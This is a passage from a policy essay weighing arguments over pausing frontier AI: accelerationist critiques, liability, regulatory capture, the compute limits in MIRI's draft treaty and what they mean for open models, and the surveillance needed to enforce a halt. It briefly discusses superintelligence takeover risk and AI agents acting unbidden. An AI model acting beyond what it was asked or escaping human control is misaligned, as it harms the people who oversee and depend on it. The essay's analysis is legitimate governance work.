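In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but those banks are now much larger.

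LeCun's charge of regulatory capture is a version of the same argument. It is a good reason to check who would write an international body's rules, who would be exempt, and whether established companies could comply more cheaply than newcomers. But examining motives can't show whether the danger is real. Andreessen concedes this, writing that the Baptists may be right and still serve as cover, and that questioning people's motives is not enough.

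He then continues to question them. He calls concern about AI risk a cult and says people whose salaries or grants come from fostering panic about AI are probably bootleggers. Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen has a financial interest too. TIME reported, citing The Information, that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. A rule that slowed AI could reduce the value of those investments, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong either.

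### The physics and the ethics of e/acc

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism (e/acc) to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. That July, Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Andreessen later put both at the top of his manifesto's list of "patron saints".

The *Notes* start from dissipative adaptation, a theory that the physicist Jeremy England developed about matter with a steady supply of energy. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a process with that of its exact reverse:

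*P*(forward) ÷ *P*(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy, or disorder, that the process produces, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Billiard balls that have rolled to a stop will practically never draw heat back out of the cloth and start moving again, because friction has produced a lot of entropy. England extended the relation to compare two possible outcomes. If all else is equal, the one that dissipates more energy is more likely.

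Jezos and bayeslord take this much further. They infer that the universe favors matter that captures energy and copies itself, and that this tendency produces life, then intelligence, then "meta-organisms" such as companies and states. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilization grow. They want to speed up the process and follow what they call the "will of the universe".

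*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but disputes the physical claim that e/acc builds on it. His result covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from outside, but as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole receives no outside energy. Even where the result applies, it predicts little. Sunlight falling on a patch of soil ends up as heat whether or not a tree grows there, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does but has no life.

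The moral claim would not follow even if the physics were right. David Hume pointed out that facts alone don't imply what people ought to do. A large share of infants once died of natural causes, and people were right to try to prevent those deaths. The LessWrong essay adds that a real law of nature doesn't need anyone's support. Someone who falls out of an airplane has no choice about obeying gravity, so if humanity can choose whether to accelerate, physics has not already determined the outcome.

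The *Notes* also differ from Andreessen on what is worth saving. He counts human lives and says technology and markets together may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence does not need a biological body. Someone content for machines to replace humanity would not count human extinction as a loss of 8.2 billion lives, so the calculation above would not persuade them.

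Their case against central control can be made without the thermodynamics. They argue that regulators work with simple models of a chaotic society and never have enough information. Even total surveillance would not help, because society is too complex for people to reduce to something they understand. A hierarchy also fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt. And regulators tend to suppress the variety that a society needs to adapt. On this last point, the *Notes* cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.

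These points apply especially to an international body. A company can leave a country with bad rules, and its success elsewhere may show that the rules were wrong. If one authority governed every country, nobody could make that comparison, and a corrupt leadership would have no rival. Jezos and bayeslord want "network states" with different rules to compete for members and capital.

But variety improves a population only because the less fit members die or fail while others survive. That is tolerable when the members are companies, but if one experiment could kill everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. Similarly, the market price of an AI service does not include the danger to people who never buy it. The argument for decentralization is strongest when mistakes are small and local, and safety advocates want a body that could halt AI because they think some mistakes would be large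 and widespread.

### Rules on uses

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen argues that companies large and small should build AI as fast as they can, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He thinks governments should punish harmful uses of AI and use it to strengthen their defenses. He points out that hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that legislators can ban new harmful uses. He rejects a general ban because AI consists of "math and code", which, unlike plutonium, anyone can obtain. He thinks enforcing one would take a world government that controlled every computer. He also considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk, which leaves little room for an agreement with Beijing.

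Laws on how AI is used deter people who fear punishment, but they do little against a terrorist who expects to die. They also fit poorly when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, since no user intended the crime. Civil liability can cover part of this gap by making someone pay for the damage. Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z) *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* sets out ten principles meant to hold wrongdoers accountable without stifling competition. The firm says that because its funds last 10 to 20 years, it has no interest in an unsafe market that collapses after a public backlash.

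Andreessen Horowitz also spends heavily on American elections. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for a single national AI policy in place of separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. This money could also affect whether the United States joins an international body, because the country can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. But not all of the committee's donors oppose limits on AI, since Brockman signed OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits.

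### Sacks and product liability

David Sacks gave the most detailed accelerationist reply to the slowdown proposals of September 2026. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now co-chairs the president's science council. He was responding to Amodei's plan for American companies, not to a proposed treaty.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. He said they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it, but they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability. In a Bloomberg interview reported by 凤凰网, he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe models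 could face civil or even criminal cases. He called safety a basic obligation for which companies should expect nothing in return. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him on the public's fears: "I think this is becoming a panic."

Sacks is right that any company can slow down on its own without permission. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors that limit output, and the agreement he recommends could be one of them. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, which might solve the problem without a broad exemption.

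He does accept some oversight. He told Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. In October, he said some ideas in a draft safety bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But he objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A minimum revenue requirement, like the one in Amodei's June plan, would spare most start-ups.

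Liability has an advantage over approval because no official has to predict which models are dangerous, and the developer, which knows its product best, has a reason to make it safe. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and no one could sue it after human extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $300 billion could spend $5 billion to remove a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society, but the developer can lose at most $300 billion, so its expected loss is only $3 billion and it saves money by taking the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

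Governments can narrow the gap by requiring insurance. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. Neither remedy would let a company pay for a disaster that cost more than all the money available. Nuclear power, Andreessen's own example, ran into this problem early. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, so in 1957 Congress capped reactor operators' liability, but the operators still needed a federal license.

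The law would also have to make developers liable. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* That would protect developers in many cases of misuse, though people could still sue over a model's own defects. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues from a free-market position that special liability rules for AI would favor rich companies over start-ups and non-profits. Accelerationists make the same complaint about licensing.

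The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with Sacks that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says this doesn't make regulation unnecessary (*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026). The European Union uses both liability and regulation. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. The EU's AI Act separately imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable models before anyone is hurt.

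## Would a halt protect incumbents, shut out open models or need mass surveillance?

Open-source advocates and accelerationists disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but both expect a halt to protect the leading companies from competition, shut out open models and force governments to spy on anyone with a powerful computer. How accurate these predictions are depends on the kind of halt.

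### Who gains from a rule

A rule favors large firms if obeying it costs every firm about the same. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that smaller firms lack the scale to spread the costs of complying with American states' varied privacy laws.

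If a company needs permission to train or release a model, it can gain by lobbying whoever grants that permission. Huddleston and DeHaven make this argument in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They worry less that the government will pick the wrong winners in AI than that it will get the power to pick them at all, and they prefer voluntary safety frameworks. In September 2026, Huddleston added in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there were better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Cato was discussing American policy, but an international body with approval rights would have the same power over more companies.

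Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can help incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. An AI rule could avoid some of this by exempting small developers, whereas the GDPR mostly did not exempt small firms.

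A pause on everyone would not help incumbents the way a permit system does, because no firm would get a permit. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Senator Sanders's proposed national pause to India's License Raj, a system of industrial permits that favored big firms that had lawyers and friends in government. But the License Raj helped those firms by giving them permits.

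A pause could still protect the leaders if it let them keep selling their existing models while nobody could train better ones. Newcomers couldn't overtake them, and the leaders would save the cost of training successors. Regulators could let newcomers catch up by setting the limit at the leaders' current level, but then more companies would have models as dangerous as today's best.

| Rule | Leading companies | Newcomers | Open models |
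|---|---|---|---|
| License for powerful models | Can afford to comply and to lobby | Pay a larger share of revenue, unless exempt | Could fail a test that relies on safeguards users can remove |
| Low cap on training compute | Cannot train bigger models but keep their existing ones | Cannot match the leaders' existing models | Old copies survive, but new ones must stay under the cap |
| Ban on superintelligence only | Lose the product they are racing to build | Face the same ban but can compete below it | Remain legal below the line, wherever regulators draw it |

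OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the claim that strict safety rules mainly help large AI companies. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

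This is evidence against the capture theory, but it isn't strong, because a company may support only the rules it can shape and fight the rest. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, a year before OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Huamani reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had gone further on June 4, becoming the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

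Anthropic's timing made critics suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf, however, objects only to the industry policing itself, not to policing by others, and he thinks an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

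Karpf also notes that Anthropic was boasting about a potential $30 trillion market. Much of that presumably depends on models the company has not built yet, so a halt would be expensive for it. Amodei and Altman have asked only for a slower pace. That fits the capture theory better than a call for a ban would, because a company that stays in business under supervision can profit from rules that burden its rivals.

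Safety advocates sometimes criticize the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, organized a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports its main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Some accelerationists signed too, so a signature did not imply support for a halt. The statement makes it implausible that the center is a front for Anthropic. The rules the center wants could still help Anthropic by accident, as Andreessen's sincere Baptists helped the bootleggers.

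### What a compute limit would do to open models

The effect on open models is easier to calculate, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a draft treaty that includes specific figures. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a body with the power to halt AI development. Its technical staff could order a developer to pause a training run. They would report to a council, initially made up of just the United States and China, and each member would have a veto.

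The draft sets four limits on training compute:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

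compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word). The 6 is there because each weight takes about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24, more than three times the limit. The table applies the same formula to a smaller model from Meta and to GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026.

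| Open model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Legal only with approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it too. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods will make future models trained with the same compute more capable.

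The treaty would not remove models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025 and accept that nobody can stop people from using the open ones. Most people could also keep modifying them. Someone could train DeepSeek-V3 on another 45 billion tokens before needing approval, and on 450 billion before breaking the ban. A company adapting the model to its own documents would normally need far fewer tokens.

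Small developers would have more trouble with the approval rule. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. That run costs less than $10,000 at 2025 rental prices of roughly $2 to $3 per chip per hour. A university could easily spend more on hosting two governments' inspectors than on training the model.

MIRI's draft also restricts research. Nobody could publish or teach prohibited methods for making general-purpose AI more capable. The restrictions also cover decentralized training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored sites, which could affect the federated learning that LeCun wants countries to use in Project Tapestry. Ng (2023) warned in *Keep Open Source Free!* that barriers to open source would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States, and under MIRI's draft those countries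 would also need China's permission to do so.

Open-source advocates are therefore right about this treaty. It would apply the same limits to closed models, but OpenAI and Google could keep selling those they had already trained with far more compute. A higher limit would do much less harm. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 fall below the 10^25 threshold in Amodei's June plan, so whether open models survive would depend largely on the limit negotiators choose.

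### Watching chips and watching people

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

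Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years. The pause he proposes would exempt specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, and would use the time to make them more reliable and to help repair critical infrastructure. He was talking about American politics, and he thinks the midterm elections have made it possible to discuss a pause openly there.

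Others share Hodak's worry. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues that a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence is a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computation.

The surveillance a halt needs depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes a huge data center, inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. Only a few companies design and make advanced chips, and two or three dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory. Owners would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared site.

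Inspectors at these sites could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Close inspection is normal in dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

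The difficulty is finding undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Based on their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching a cheat in time if a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations, but they could easily be too late if it takes only 10^24.

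Better algorithms make this problem worse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*).

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in 4.2 years. Their rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a hundredfold fall takes between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

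Ho's data end in 2023, before AI did much AI research, and progress may now be faster. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same drop would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By Ho's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, inspectors would have to lower their limits at the same rate. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would drop from 16 unmonitored H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI researchers acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. A halt on large training runs might slow this progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods, but would not stop it.

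This is why MIRI wants to restrict research, which would mean monitoring people rather than machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Inspectors might also have to watch how people use existing models. If a company can use its current models to invent better training methods, inspectors who watch only for training will miss it. In August 2025 MIRI's authors thought it was enough to control training, because running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption has become harder to defend, since by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. Checking what models are working on would be much more intrusive than checking for training.

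Hodak's phrase therefore exaggerates what a pause of a year or two would require, but it becomes more accurate the longer a halt lasts, and MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This assumes that somebody could control the superintelligence, which they think is unlikely with current methods. Their reply is more persuasive to people who fear a dictator with obedient AI than to people like LeCun, who do not expect superintelligence soon and would have to accept the surveillance to prevent it.

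### If China does not comply

A halt could also fail if a major country ignored it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, argues that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. When Anthropic called for a global mechanism in June, it said that without one, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

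Criminals would not comply either. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more human labor, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. A pause would let attackers catch up. But the leading models would no longer be improving, and defenders could meanwhile use existing models to find and fix flaws.

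The usual reply to concerns about China is a conditional halt, in which one company or country stops first and starts again if the others don't follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends this approach and suggests moving staff to safety research and products during the pause instead of firing them. If the approach fails, the country that paused loses some time but stays in the race. Irving admits that such a promise is hard to keep, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. For example, a satellite picture of a new data center in China does not show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

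A treaty could reduce this ambiguity by starting with inspections. Each side would declare its chips, let the other check them, and stop training only when both were satisfied. If one side later shut out the inspectors, the other could resume training. MIRI proposes reaching its full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Verification would not give either government a reason to join. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. China might object that American companies could keep using their better existing models. Threats would also work less well on China than on most countries, because it is developing its own supply of AI chips and so depends less on foreign ones. Both governments would have to fear superintelligence more than each other, and enough to let the other's inspectors into their data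 centers, which neither has offered to do.
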